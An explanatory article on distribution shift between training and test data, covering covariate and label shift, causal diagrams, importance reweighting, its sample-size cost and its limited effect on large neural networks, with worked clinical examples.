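# Distribution shift between training and test data: what reweighting and causal methods can guarantee

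## What does it mean for training and test data to differ?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data people later use it on. Standard training assumes that the training examples and all later cases are random draws from a single population, which is often false. Hospitals, for example, buy models trained on other hospitals' patients and keep using them while their own patients, equipment and record-keeping change. Two families of methods try to correct for the shift. Reweighting gives more influence to the training examples that resemble the new data. With causal methods, researchers ask which part of the process behind the data has changed, and then work out what still holds. The guarantees of both depend on assumptions about what the old and new data have in common.

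A recent example is the Computational Barthel Index Tool, which predicts whether an older patient will need help with nine everyday activities, such as bathing, eating and walking, now or up to a year ahead. Its developers built it from US Department of Veterans Affairs records. In *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026) ran it unchanged on 843,836 nursing-home patients from outside that system. Men account for 96.8% of the assessments in the veterans' data and 37.0% in the nursing homes. The nursing-home patients were also almost eight years older on average and much more dependent. Such models are usually scored by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not (0.5 is chance). The mean AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.693 for predictions of present dependence,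 and from 0.725 to 0.592 for predictions a year ahead.

The change in the mix of sexes does not by itself explain the drop, even though the model had learned almost entirely from men. If nothing else had changed, the model should have done about as well on the nursing-home men as on the veterans, but a year ahead it scored 0.582 on those men and 0.595 on the women. Even models that Ngana and colleagues rebuilt from scratch on nursing-home records reached only 0.682 a year ahead, so part of the drop seems to come from prediction with these inputs being harder in this group. They list several possible causes for the rest, including coding practices, clinical measurement and the way each cohort came together, but do not single one out.

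### Source, target, risk and overlap

Write X for the inputs of a model, Y for the outcome it predicts, and f for the model itself. The source distribution P is the joint distribution of X and Y in the training data. The target distribution Q is their joint distribution where the model is in use. A loss L(Y, f(X)) measures how bad a single prediction is, for instance by its squared error, and the risk of f is its average loss under a stated distribution:

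R_P(f) = E_P[L(Y, f(X))] and R_Q(f) = E_Q[L(Y, f(X))].

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the f with the smallest average loss on the training examples. Developers then check f on held-out examples. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) points out that randomly splitting one dataset gives both parts the same distribution, so this check estimates R_P, but the user cares about R_Q.

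A model also has a separate R_Q for each place it is used. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled outside evaluations and got 0.65, with single sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. The second version does much better, but its AUC still ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

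Overlap requires P(x) to be above zero wherever Q(x) is, so anything that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. The source can be broader than the target without violating this condition. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a heart failure dataset that contains only men, where no weighting of the records can supply data on women. Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by the ratio of its target density to its source density. Even when overlap holds, this can put heavy weight on a few records. The veterans' data contain so few women that matching the nursing homes on sex alone would count each woman's record about twenty times. Overlap must also hold for combinations of inputs, since a dataset may contain women and people over ninety but no women over ninety.

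### Three kinds of shift

Any joint distribution splits into two factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

Both factorizations are always true by algebra, but claiming that one of the factors is the same in P and Q is an assumption.

- Covariate shift: the distribution of inputs changes, and Q(y|x) = P(y|x). A model meets older patients than it trained on, but patients with the same inputs run the same risk as before.
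- Label shift: the distribution of outcomes changes, and Q(x|y) = P(x|y). A disease is more common at the new hospital but produces the same symptoms.
- Conditional shift: Q(y|x) differs from P(y|x). The same inputs now go with a different risk. Many papers call this concept shift.

These three categories overlap. Under label shift, Bayes' rule gives Q(y|x) in proportion to P(x|y)Q(y), so a change in how common a disease is will normally change P(y|x) too. For example, a person who tests positive is less likely to have the disease where it is rare. Label shift is therefore usually also a conditional shift, but it can be corrected because P(x|y) stays fixed. Papers also use these terms differently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), for example, uses "conditional shift" for a change in P(x|y).

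Covariate shift and label shift are the two most popular assumptions in the field. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes their popularity to their intuitive appeal and computational ease, and reports the criticism that neither alone is enough for common tasks. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), Butler, Riley and colleagues say that in healthcare several factors change at once more often than not.

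### Mechanisms and causal diagrams

The causal approach starts from the process that produces the data. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines a structural causal model as a set of observed variables, a set of background variables that stand for everything outside the model, a probability distribution over the background variables, and a function for each observed variable that determines its value from its direct causes and its background noise. Each function, together with its noise, is a mechanism. In a causal diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect, and a two-headed arrow joins two variables that share an unobserved cause.

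Take a simplified version of an example from Butler and colleagues, in which smoking causes lung cancer and lung cancer causes weight loss:

smoking → cancer → weight loss

- smoking = f₁(u₁)
- cancer = f₂(smoking, u₂)
- weight loss = f₃(cancer, u₃)

The noise terms u₁, u₂ and u₃ are independent of each other. The assumptions of such a diagram lie in the arrows that are missing, as Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, remarks of a similar three-variable diagram. Here there is no arrow from smoking straight to weight loss, so smoking affects weight only by way of cancer. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per mechanism:

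P(smoking) × P(cancer | smoking) × P(weight loss | cancer).

We now change one mechanism at a time and keep the other two fixed. We use invented figures for the source: half of all people smoke, 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have cancer, and 60% of people with cancer and 5% of people without it lose weight.

| What changes in the target | Cancer among smokers | Cancer among people losing weight | Cancer among smokers losing weight |
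|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 41% | 57% |
| Smoking falls from 50% to 10% of people | 10% | 19% | 57% |
| Wider screening finds cancer earlier, and only 30% of people with cancer lose weight | 10% | 26% | 40% |
| Only 5% of smokers have cancer | 5% | 27% | 39% |

When smoking becomes rarer, a model that uses both smoking and weight loss faces a covariate shift, and the risks it has learned stay correct. A model that uses weight loss alone faces a label shift, and its 41% is now more than double the true risk. The same change can therefore be a different type of shift depending on which variables the model uses. Wider screening is a conditional shift for any model that uses weight loss, but it doesn't affect a model that uses only smoking. The last two rows look almost the same among people losing weight, though one change comes from a screening policy and the other from the way smoking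 causes disease. The model that uses only smoking stays accurate under the first of these changes but not the second.

A conditional distribution can also move while the mechanism behind the outcome stays put. Working conditions affect the risk of lung cancer too. Suppose that smokers more often work with asbestos, that nobody records this, and that the asbestos plants then close. Lungs respond to smoke and asbestos exactly as before, yet cancer among smokers becomes rarer. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) proves the general point. With an unobserved cause C,

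P(y|x) = Σ_c P(y|x, c) P(c|x),

and even if the first term under the sum never changes, the weights P(c|x) may.

### An invariance and the reason for it

Whether Q(y|x) = P(y|x) holds depends only on the two distributions, but knowing what causes what can give a reason to expect it. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) made an argument for this that much later work takes up. It suggests that the mechanism producing an effect from its cause does not depend on the distribution of the cause, so a change in that distribution is no reason to expect a change in the distribution of the effect given the cause. If X causes Y, this supports assuming covariate shift. The paper's example is predicting from the genome sequence how cells splice genetic transcripts, where the basic machinery may be the same across species whose genomes differ. If Y causes X, the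 same principle supports assuming label shift. In handwriting recognition, the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so one should expect P(x|y) to stay the same.

The argument assumes that cause and effect share no unobserved cause, and the asbestos example shows what happens when they do. The invariance can also hold for different reasons. Dockès and colleagues simulate estimating a tumour's volume from a scan, where Y causes X because the tumour affects the image. If the researchers discard scans only because of the image itself, say for being too noisy, P(y|x) is the same in the scans they keep as in all scans. The shift is then a covariate shift, not the label shift we would expect from the argument above. If instead patients who received a low dose of contrast agent are less likely to enter the data, P(y|x) does change, because the dose affects the image and is not one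 of the model's inputs.

So the invariance of P(y|x) and the causal story are separate claims, and one can hold without the other. The causal story is useful in practice because it helps predict whether P(y|x) will stay the same under changes that have not happened yet. Someone who has only seen P(y|x) hold between two hospitals has no particular reason to expect it to hold at a third.

### What "no guarantee" means

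Without further assumptions, a developer who knows P(x, y) and Q(x) exactly but has no labels from the target can conclude nothing about R_Q(f). Suppose the model sorts cases into two classes. The true target label could match the model's answer on every input, giving an error rate of 0%, or be the opposite on every input, giving an error rate of 100%. Both possibilities fit what the developer knows, because the developer knows nothing about Q(y|x). *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be computed if and only if the assumptions about the shift, together with P(x, y) and Q(x), leave just one possible Q(y|x).

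A method therefore has no guarantee when the data alone imply no bound on its target risk. Such a method can still perform well. A second version of the Barthel tool, which also receives an earlier assessment of the patient, scored 0.947 for present dependence among the veterans and 0.940 in the nursing homes, though no theorem guaranteed this. A guarantee has the form "if this assumption holds, the target risk is at most this much", so it is only as credible as the assumption.

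Standard adaptation can still have guarantees when P(y|x) changes, as long as enough else stays fixed to determine Q(y|x). Label shift, for example, changes P(y|x), but we can compute Q(y|x) from P(x|y) and the new rate of the outcome. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* therefore makes a common mistake when it says that standard adaptation can guarantee nothing once P(y|x) changes.

### The dispute

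Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal diagrams, writes that the problem of robustness, "in its broadest form, requires a causal model of the environment", which statistics alone cannot supply. His reason, which the last two rows of the table illustrate, is that a change in observed associations does not reveal which mechanism produced it, and different mechanisms call for different corrections. Butler and colleagues agree, and give the example of a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the two hospitals use different monitors. The solution is to calibrate the measurements, since reweighting does not help.

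Much of machine learning instead assumes that some conditional distribution stays the same and corrects for whatever else has changed, without specifying why it changed. Dockès and colleagues defend this predictive approach by pointing out that a raised temperature is a useful sign of illness whether it is a cause or a consequence. They also warn against borrowing causal tools carelessly. When they predicted who smokes in UK Biobank, a large British health study, they tried first removing the effect of age from the inputs, as one might to adjust for a confounder. This made predictions worse in every combination of training and test ages they tried. The result counts against that technique but doesn't contradict Pearl, who calls for a model of what changed, not for removing age from the inputs. Dockès and colleagues themselves use causal structure to work out which kind of shift they face.

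The disagreement is over how much one has to know before relying on an invariance. Pearl's qualifier "in its broadest form" allows for narrow problems in which a stable P(y|x) is a good bet. A defender of causal methods will answer that this bet is already a belief about mechanisms, stated without its grounds. But diagrams express beliefs too. Pearl notes that when a diagram has an arrow between every pair of variables, as in his example of a drug, recovery and gender, no data on those variables can contradict it. Butler and colleagues concede that diagrams of real systems are often incomplete or wrong. In the nursing homes, someone who reweights would reweight the veterans' records to match the new residents on age, sex and diagnoses, then trust the learned risks. Someone who draws a diagram would first want to know whether a nurse in a nursing home and a clinician at a veterans' hospital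 mean the same thing when they record that a patient needs help with bathing.

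## What does reweighting guarantee when its assumption is true?

Under covariate shift with overlap, a developer who has unlimited data and the right weights can compute a model's exact target risk by reweighting labelled source data. With a finite sample, the accuracy of the estimate depends on how unequal the weights are. Whether weighting also produces a better model depends on what kind of model the developer trains.

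### The reweighting identity

Write w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) for the ratio of target density to source density at the input x. The derivation starts from the definition of target risk and rewrites one factor at a time:

1. R_Q(f) = ∫∫ L(y, f(x)) Q(y|x) Q(x) dy dx, by definition.
2. R_Q(f) = ∫∫ L(y, f(x)) P(y|x) Q(x) dy dx. This line uses Q(y|x) = P(y|x), and it is the only one that does.
3. R_Q(f) = ∫∫ L(y, f(x)) P(y|x) w(x) P(x) dy dx. This line multiplies and divides by P(x), which requires overlap.
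4. R_Q(f) = E_P[w(X) L(Y, f(X))], since P(y|x)P(x) is the source distribution.

Kimura and Hino (2024) give the same derivation in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. The developer estimates the last expectation by averaging w(x)L(y, f(x)) over n source examples. For a fixed model f, this weighted average is unbiased, so its mean over possible source samples equals R_Q(f). Weighted training picks the f with the smallest weighted average.

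In the smoking example, a model that predicts that nobody has cancer has an error rate equal to the cancer rate. In the source, where half of all people smoke, that rate is 5.5%. If smoking falls to 10% of people, each smoker gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each non-smoker a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted error rate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 1% = 1.9%, which is the cancer rate in the target. If the risk among smokers also halves, to 5%, the true error rate is 1.4%, but the calculation still gives 1.9% because it uses only the source labels and the new share of smokers.

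In general, when line 2 is false, the weighted average differs from R_Q(f) by the difference between the expected loss under Q(y|x) and under P(y|x), averaged over target inputs. This gap does not depend on the weights, so estimating them better cannot reduce it.

The identity also applies to validation. Ordinary cross-validation tests on held-out training data, so it estimates R_P. Kimura and Hino show that multiplying each held-out loss by w(x) gives an almost unbiased estimate of R_Q instead. They also cite experiments by Kouw and Loog in which several weighted estimates were consistently below the true error.

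### Estimating the weights

Developers rarely know w(x), so they have to estimate it from unlabelled source and target inputs. One way is to estimate both densities and divide the target density by the source density. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007) call this approach naive in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*. Where the source density is small, a slight error in estimating it causes a large error in the ratio.

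A common alternative turns the problem into classification:

1. Pool n_P source inputs with n_Q target inputs, and label each one by where it came from.
2. Train a classifier to predict that label. Write η(x) for the probability it gives that an input x came from the target.
3. By Bayes' rule, the odds η(x)/(1 − η(x)) equal n_Q Q(x) / (n_P P(x)) if the classifier's probabilities are right.
4. Multiply the odds by n_P/n_Q to get w(x).

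In the example of the veterans and the nursing homes, suppose sex is the only input and each group contributes the same number of records. Women make up 3.2% of the veterans' assessments and 63.0% of the nursing homes'. The probability that a woman's record comes from the nursing homes is therefore 0.630/(0.630 + 0.032), or about 95%, and the odds give her the same weight as before, about 20. If the classifier estimates that probability at 97%, her weight becomes 32.

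This sensitivity is the method's main weakness. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, object that weights from logistic regression, a simple classifier of this kind, lack a theoretical justification. Step 3 provides one, but only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. A classifier can rank inputs well and still give bad weights because its probabilities are wrong. Accuracy matters most near η(x) = 1, where the weights are largest.

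Other methods fit the ratio directly. Least-squares importance fitting finds the function ŵ that minimises E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X))²]. We don't know w, but expanding the square gives E_P[ŵ(X)²] − 2E_Q[ŵ(X)] plus a constant, and we can estimate both expectations from unlabelled inputs. Kernel mean matching weights the source inputs so that they match the target inputs on a very large set of averages. All such estimates get much worse when source and target are far apart. Kimura and Hino describe a remedy called telescoping, which builds a chain of intermediate datasets between them and multiplies the ratios between neighbours.

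None of these methods makes estimating w easy. In *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), Cosma Shalizi points out that w is a probability density relative to P, so estimating it is as hard as estimating a density. Density estimation is very hard when there are many inputs.

### Correcting label shift

Under label shift, the same derivation works with the other factorization. Since Q(x, y) = P(x|y)Q(y), the target risk equals E_P[w(Y) L(Y, f(X))] with w(y) = Q(y)/P(y). The developer now has to estimate only one weight per class instead of a function of all the inputs. But without target labels, the developer can't count how often each class occurs in the target data.

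Lipton and colleagues estimate the class frequencies from a classifier's outputs. In their example, a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays was trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease, and in January it starts flagging 5% of patients. The true rate is probably not 5%, because the model makes mistakes, but under label shift it makes them at known rates. Its output depends only on the X-ray, and the X-rays of both sick and healthy patients look the same as before. So the model still flags the same share of sick patients as it did before, and the same share of healthy ones.

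Suppose that a different model flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and that 10% of source patients are sick. In the target it flags 38% of patients. If q is the share of sick patients in the target, then

0.38 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q),

which gives q = 40%. The weights are 0.4/0.1 = 4 for sick patients and 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for healthy ones. With k classes this becomes a system of k linear equations. Let C be the confusion matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of source examples that the model puts in class i and that belong to class j. Let b be the vector of the shares of target examples that the model puts in each class. Then Cw = b, and the weights are w = C⁻¹b.

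This method, black box shift estimation, needs the classifier neither to be accurate nor to give good probabilities. It needs C to be invertible. In the two-class case that fails only if the model flags sick and healthy patients at the same rate, since its outputs then carry no information about q. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones, and they bound the error for n labelled source examples and m unlabelled target examples:

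‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ²) (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m).

Here c is a constant and σ is the smallest singular value of C, which is close to zero when the classifier confuses some classes almost completely. The bound does not depend on the dimension of the input, so the method can work on images with thousands of pixels. The term ‖w‖² grows when a class that is rare in the source becomes common in the target. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise anyone who can choose the training examples but does not know Q(y) in advance to collect equal numbers from each class.

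If C is too close to singular, the algorithm sets all the weights to one, which is ordinary training. It also replaces negative weights with zero, since a negative weight would reward the model for getting an example wrong. For example, if our model flagged only 8% of target patients, the equation would give q = −3% and therefore a negative weight. The cause could be sampling noise when the disease has become rare, or a false label shift assumption.

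In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, Lipton and colleagues estimated the shifts accurately and improved the classifiers' predictions. They created the shifts by resampling the classes, so the assumption was true by construction. Kernel mean matching, the main competing method, could not handle more than about 8,000 examples. After submitting the paper, they learned that epidemiologists had used the same estimator in 1966 to correct for errors in screening tests. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (Azizzadenesheli, Liu and colleagues, 2019) regularises the weights and bounds the target risk of the final classifier. Again, the bound does not depend on the number of inputs.

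### What happens without overlap

Suppose a share ε of the target lies where the source density is zero. Line 3 of the derivation then fails for that share, and the weighted average converges to the part of the target risk that comes from the rest of the target. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the missing part is between 0 and ε. A weighted error rate of 5% with ε = 10% therefore means a target error rate between 5% and 15%, and the source data cannot narrow this range.

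The true weights would reveal such a gap, because they average exactly 1 over the source when overlap holds and would average 0.9 here. But many procedures rescale the weights to average 1, which hides the gap. The overlap condition is easier to check for label shift, at least for known classes, because it requires only that the source contain every class that occurs in the target. A disease that is new in the target violates this condition, and the confusion matrix has no row for that disease.

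### The price in sample size

Unequal weights make the weighted average less reliable, even when the weights are exact and overlap holds. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) shows that this loss of reliability depends on the second moment of the weights, E_P[w²], which equals 1 when the source and target distributions are the same and grows as they differ more.

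Suppose that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and that no weight exceeds M. For a fixed model, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n source examples,

R_Q(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_P[w²] log(1/δ)/n),

where R̂_w(f) is the weighted average loss. If the developer chooses f from a finite set of candidate models, log(1/δ) becomes log(number of candidates) + log(1/δ). The largest weight M appears only in a term that shrinks like 1/n, while the second moment appears in the slower term, so for large n the second moment decides. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the weights are bounded, the sample is large enough and the candidates include a model that is always wrong, then with some fixed probability the weighted average of at least one candidate is off by √((E_P[w²] − 1)/(4n)) or more. No cleverer proof can therefore remove the second moment from guarantees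 of this kind.

The bound is easier to interpret using the effective sample size, n/E_P[w²]. If the losses have the same random noise at every input, a weighted average over n examples is about as noisy as an unweighted average over n/E_P[w²] examples. When we match the veterans' records to the nursing homes on sex alone, the second moment is 0.37²/0.968 + 0.63²/0.032 = 12.5, so 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 800. With δ = 5%, the bound adds 9 percentage points to the weighted error rate, compared with 2.5 points for 10,000 unweighted records.

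For continuous inputs, take P = N(0, 1) and Q = N(m, 1), two normal distributions with the same spread whose means differ by m. The weight is w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and its second moment is

E_P[w²] = exp(−m²) E_P[exp(2mX)] = exp(−m²) exp(2m²) = exp(m²).

| Shift m, in standard deviations | Second moment | What 10,000 examples are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.003 | 9,975 |
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 7,788 |
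| 1 | 2.72 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 183 |
| 3 | 8,103 | about 1 |

Shalizi uses the shift of 0.05 to show that the largest weight is a poor guide to how much harm the weights do. The two distributions are almost the same, yet w(x) grows without limit as x increases. The largest weights belong to inputs that almost never occur in either distribution, so they do little harm. For unbounded weights with a finite second moment, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that shrinks like n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2). Halving the bound therefore takes about six times as much data instead of four times as much.

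At m = 3 overlap still holds, but it is of little use. The largest of 10,000 draws from the source is usually about 3.8, and a fifth of the target lies above that. The weighted average contains no information about this fifth, just as if overlap had failed. It is still unbiased, because rare samples contain an extreme input with a very large weight, but in a typical sample it is too low. This may partly explain the underestimates that Kouw and Loog found. The developer may not notice the problem, because an effective sample size computed from the observed weights will usually be in the dozens instead of about one. The second moment at m = 3 comes mostly from inputs near 6, which a sample of 10,000 almost never contains.

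The second moment of the weights multiplies across independent inputs. If 20 such inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, it is exp(20 × 0.25) = 148, and 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of 67. Recording asbestos exposure in the earlier example would make Q(y|x) = P(y|x) true again, but every further input that shifts makes the weights more unequal.

Reweighting can fail even when the source and target have the same mean. Cortes and colleagues consider a source N(0, 1) and a target N(0, 100), which is ten times as wide. The second moment of the weights is then infinite, and the few most extreme source examples outweigh all the others together. For normal distributions, the second moment is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. They tested ratios of the two standard deviations on both sides of this limit in a two-dimensional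 classification problem, with 40 runs each. At a ratio of 0.75, weighted training soon succeeded. At 0.3, its error with 5,000 training examples was still close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Under label shift, the second moment of the weights is often smaller, because the weights vary only between classes. If pneumonia rises from 0.1% of patients in the source data to 5% in the target, the second moment is only 3.4, even though each pneumonia case gets a weight of 50. But that figure applies to the average loss over all patients. Only about ten of 10,000 source patients have pneumonia, so the developer has only those ten cases to learn how the model handles the disease.

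Several methods accept some bias in return for less noise. Kimura and Hino describe two: flattened weights, w(x)^λ with λ between 0 and 1, and relative weights, Q(x)/((1 − λ)P(x) + λQ(x)), which can never exceed 1/λ. In the normal example, apart from a constant factor, w(x)^λ is the correct weight for a target at λm. With m = 2 and λ = ½, flattening makes 10,000 examples worth 3,679 instead of 183, but the weights correct for a shift of 1 when the real shift is 2. Another option is to cap the weights, though Cortes and colleagues warn that this does not always help.

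### When weights improve the model

An accurate estimate of target risk is useful in itself, but weighted training does not always produce a better model than ordinary training. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), the classic analysis, shows that the benefit depends on whether the model class is well specified, meaning that it contains the true relation between X and Y, or misspecified.

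Suppose a class of models p_θ(y|x) contains the true conditional distribution, with parameter value θ*. Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3* that, with the negative log-likelihood as the loss, the expected loss of θ at every input x exceeds that of θ* by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted distributions, which is never negative. So θ* minimizes the expected loss at each x, and therefore the average loss under any distribution of inputs. Ordinary training converges to θ* without weights, and weighted training would too, but often with more noise.

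When a model class is misspecified, no model in it is best everywhere, so the model with the lowest average error depends on the distribution of inputs. Suppose that y = x² exactly, that the developer fits a straight line, and that the inputs are N(0, 1) in the source and N(2, 1) in the target. The best line for the source is y = 1, and the best line for the target is y = 4x − 3. In the target, the source's line has an average squared error of 34, and the target's line has an error of 2. Ordinary training converges to the source's line however much source data it gets, while weighted training converges to the target's line. A developer who fits a quadratic instead doesn't need weights, because that class contains the true function.

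Much of the theory finds weighting unnecessary for flexible models, but mostly because it assumes that the model class contains the true function. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, also cover the case where it does not. They study kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves, depending on the choice of kernel. They prove that without weights the fitted function converges to the best approximation within the class for the source inputs, and with the correct weights it converges to the best one for the target inputs. The two coincide if the class contains the true function. Even a flexible class may not contain it, for instance when the class has only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. They also find that a well-chosen cap on the weights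 can speed up convergence.

A more flexible model class is usually closer to being well specified, so weighting should usually help less. When the effective sample size is small, noise from the weights can then easily add more error than the remaining misspecification does.

### Neural networks that fit the training data

In large neural networks, weights may also have no lasting effect on training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each. They tried 17 class weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Early in training, the weights affected the share of test images that the network classified as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relation between the two. All the networks trained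 on the full data without regularisation reached a test accuracy between 80% and 85%.

On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models also gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison slightly favors the weighted models, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine starting points for each weighting, which removes much of the random disagreement. Still, a 256-fold change in the weights apparently made little difference by the end of training.

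The explanation is that weights determine how a model trades off errors on different examples. A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A network that can fit every training example avoids this trade-off, because it can drive all the losses towards zero together, whatever their weights. For linear classifiers, earlier theory showed that training on separable data converges to the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest training examples. This boundary depends only on where the examples lie, so the weights do not change it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later developed a formal account of the effect that Byrd and Lipton had observed.

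Byrd and Lipton also tested how far the finding extends:

- Flipping 5% of the training labels made no real difference, because the network could fit the wrong labels too.
- When they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four.
- L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.
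- A residual network with batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of the signals between layers, still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs. Without batch normalisation the effect faded as before. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why.
- Removing examples of one class from the training set did change the predictions, and giving the other class a lower weight to compensate did not undo the change.

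Most of these tests measure how often a network predicts each class, not its target risk. One experiment did simulate label shift in the test data, using all ten classes of photographs. Weighting improved accuracy early in training, but the benefit then wore off. Lipton and colleagues trained their photograph classifier for only ten epochs, so their label-shift results may reflect this early benefit.

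Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a broader version that allows the weights to change at every training step. This covers methods that keep raising the weight of whichever group the model currently handles worst. In a linear model with more parameters than training examples and a squared loss, each training step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters that training can reach from its starting point fits every label, so any weighting that reaches zero training error ends there, as does ERM. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six images of digits, five zeros and a one, on which ordinary training, fixed weights and changing weights all arrive at the same parameters.

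They extend the result to very wide neural networks with a squared loss, provided each example's weight converges to a positive value. The gap between the weighted network's predictions and ERM's shrinks to zero as the width grows. L2 regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data, because if the training error still falls below ε, the gap is at most of order √ε. For classification, the results cover only linear models and regularised wide networks.

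These theorems show that weighting ends up equivalent to ERM under their conditions, but not that ERM performs well in the target. A network can fit all its training data and still be wrong between the training points, in which case correct weights might have helped if they had affected the result. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may behave differently from the very wide ones in their proofs, and that reweighting with early stopping can beat ERM on some easy tasks. The theorems also don't cover networks trained for too few epochs to fit their training data.

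One way to keep the weights effective as training continues is to change the loss. The usual logistic loss falls exponentially as an example's margin grows, so multiplying it by 256 has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 256, or about 5.5. That reduction becomes negligible as margins grow during training. If the loss instead falls like 1/margin², multiplying it by 256 is equivalent to dividing the margin by 16, which matters as much for large margins as for small ones. Zhai and colleagues cite a proof that losses of this kind make the final linear classifier depend on the weights.

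Byrd and Lipton end by asking for a principled way to choose when to stop training, or how strongly to regularise, when weights matter. The identity suggests one, since it holds for any fixed model, including a network whose training was unaffected by the weights. A developer can compute the weighted loss on held-out source examples after each epoch and keep the network with the lowest loss. Weighting reduces the effective sample size of the held-out set in the same way, so at a shift of two standard deviations, 10,000 held-out examples would compare the candidates about as reliably as 183 labelled target examples.

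## Can unlabelled test data show which assumption is true?

In general, unlabelled target data cannot show whether covariate shift, label shift or neither holds. The same data can fit all three possibilities, and each leads to a different conclusion about the target. This can happen even with one yes-or-no input and one yes-or-no outcome.

### One dataset with several answers

Let Y = 1 mean that a patient has a lung disease, and X = 1 that someone has ticked a certain box on the patient's form. In the source, half of the forms have a tick, and the disease affects 80% of patients with a tick and 20% of those without:

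P(X=1) = 0.5, P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.8, P(Y=1|X=0) = 0.2.

So half of the source patients are sick, and 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy have a tick on their forms. At the target hospital, nobody has diagnosed the patients yet, but 68% of the forms have a tick, so Q(X=1) = 0.68. The developer wants to know how many of the target patients are sick.

Under covariate shift, the risks with and without a tick stay at 0.8 and 0.2, so

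Q(Y=1) = 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2 = 0.608.

Under label shift, the shares of sick and healthy patients who have a tick stay at 0.8 and 0.2. If q is the share of sick patients, then 0.68 = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which gives q = 0.80. By Bayes' rule, the risks are now

Q(Y=1|X=1) = 0.8 × 0.8/0.68 ≈ 0.94 and Q(Y=1|X=0) = 0.2 × 0.8/0.32 = 0.50.

If neither assumption holds, Q(Y=1) = 0.68a + 0.32b, where a and b are the unknown risks with and without a tick. Unlabelled data put no limits on a and b, so Q(Y=1) can take any value from 0 to 1. For example, 68% of the forms would also have ticks if the disease were just as common as before but staff at the target hospital ticked the box more readily, for 96% of the sick and 40% of the healthy.

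| What the developer assumes | Risk with a tick | Risk without a tick | Share of patients who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.608 |
| Label shift | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Same disease rate, readier ticking | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

More unlabelled data do not help show which assumption is true. If the source distribution is known exactly, an estimate of Q(Y=1) from 100 target forms has a standard error of about 0.03 under covariate shift and 0.08 under label shift. With a million forms, both standard errors are below 0.001, but the two estimates still differ by 0.19.

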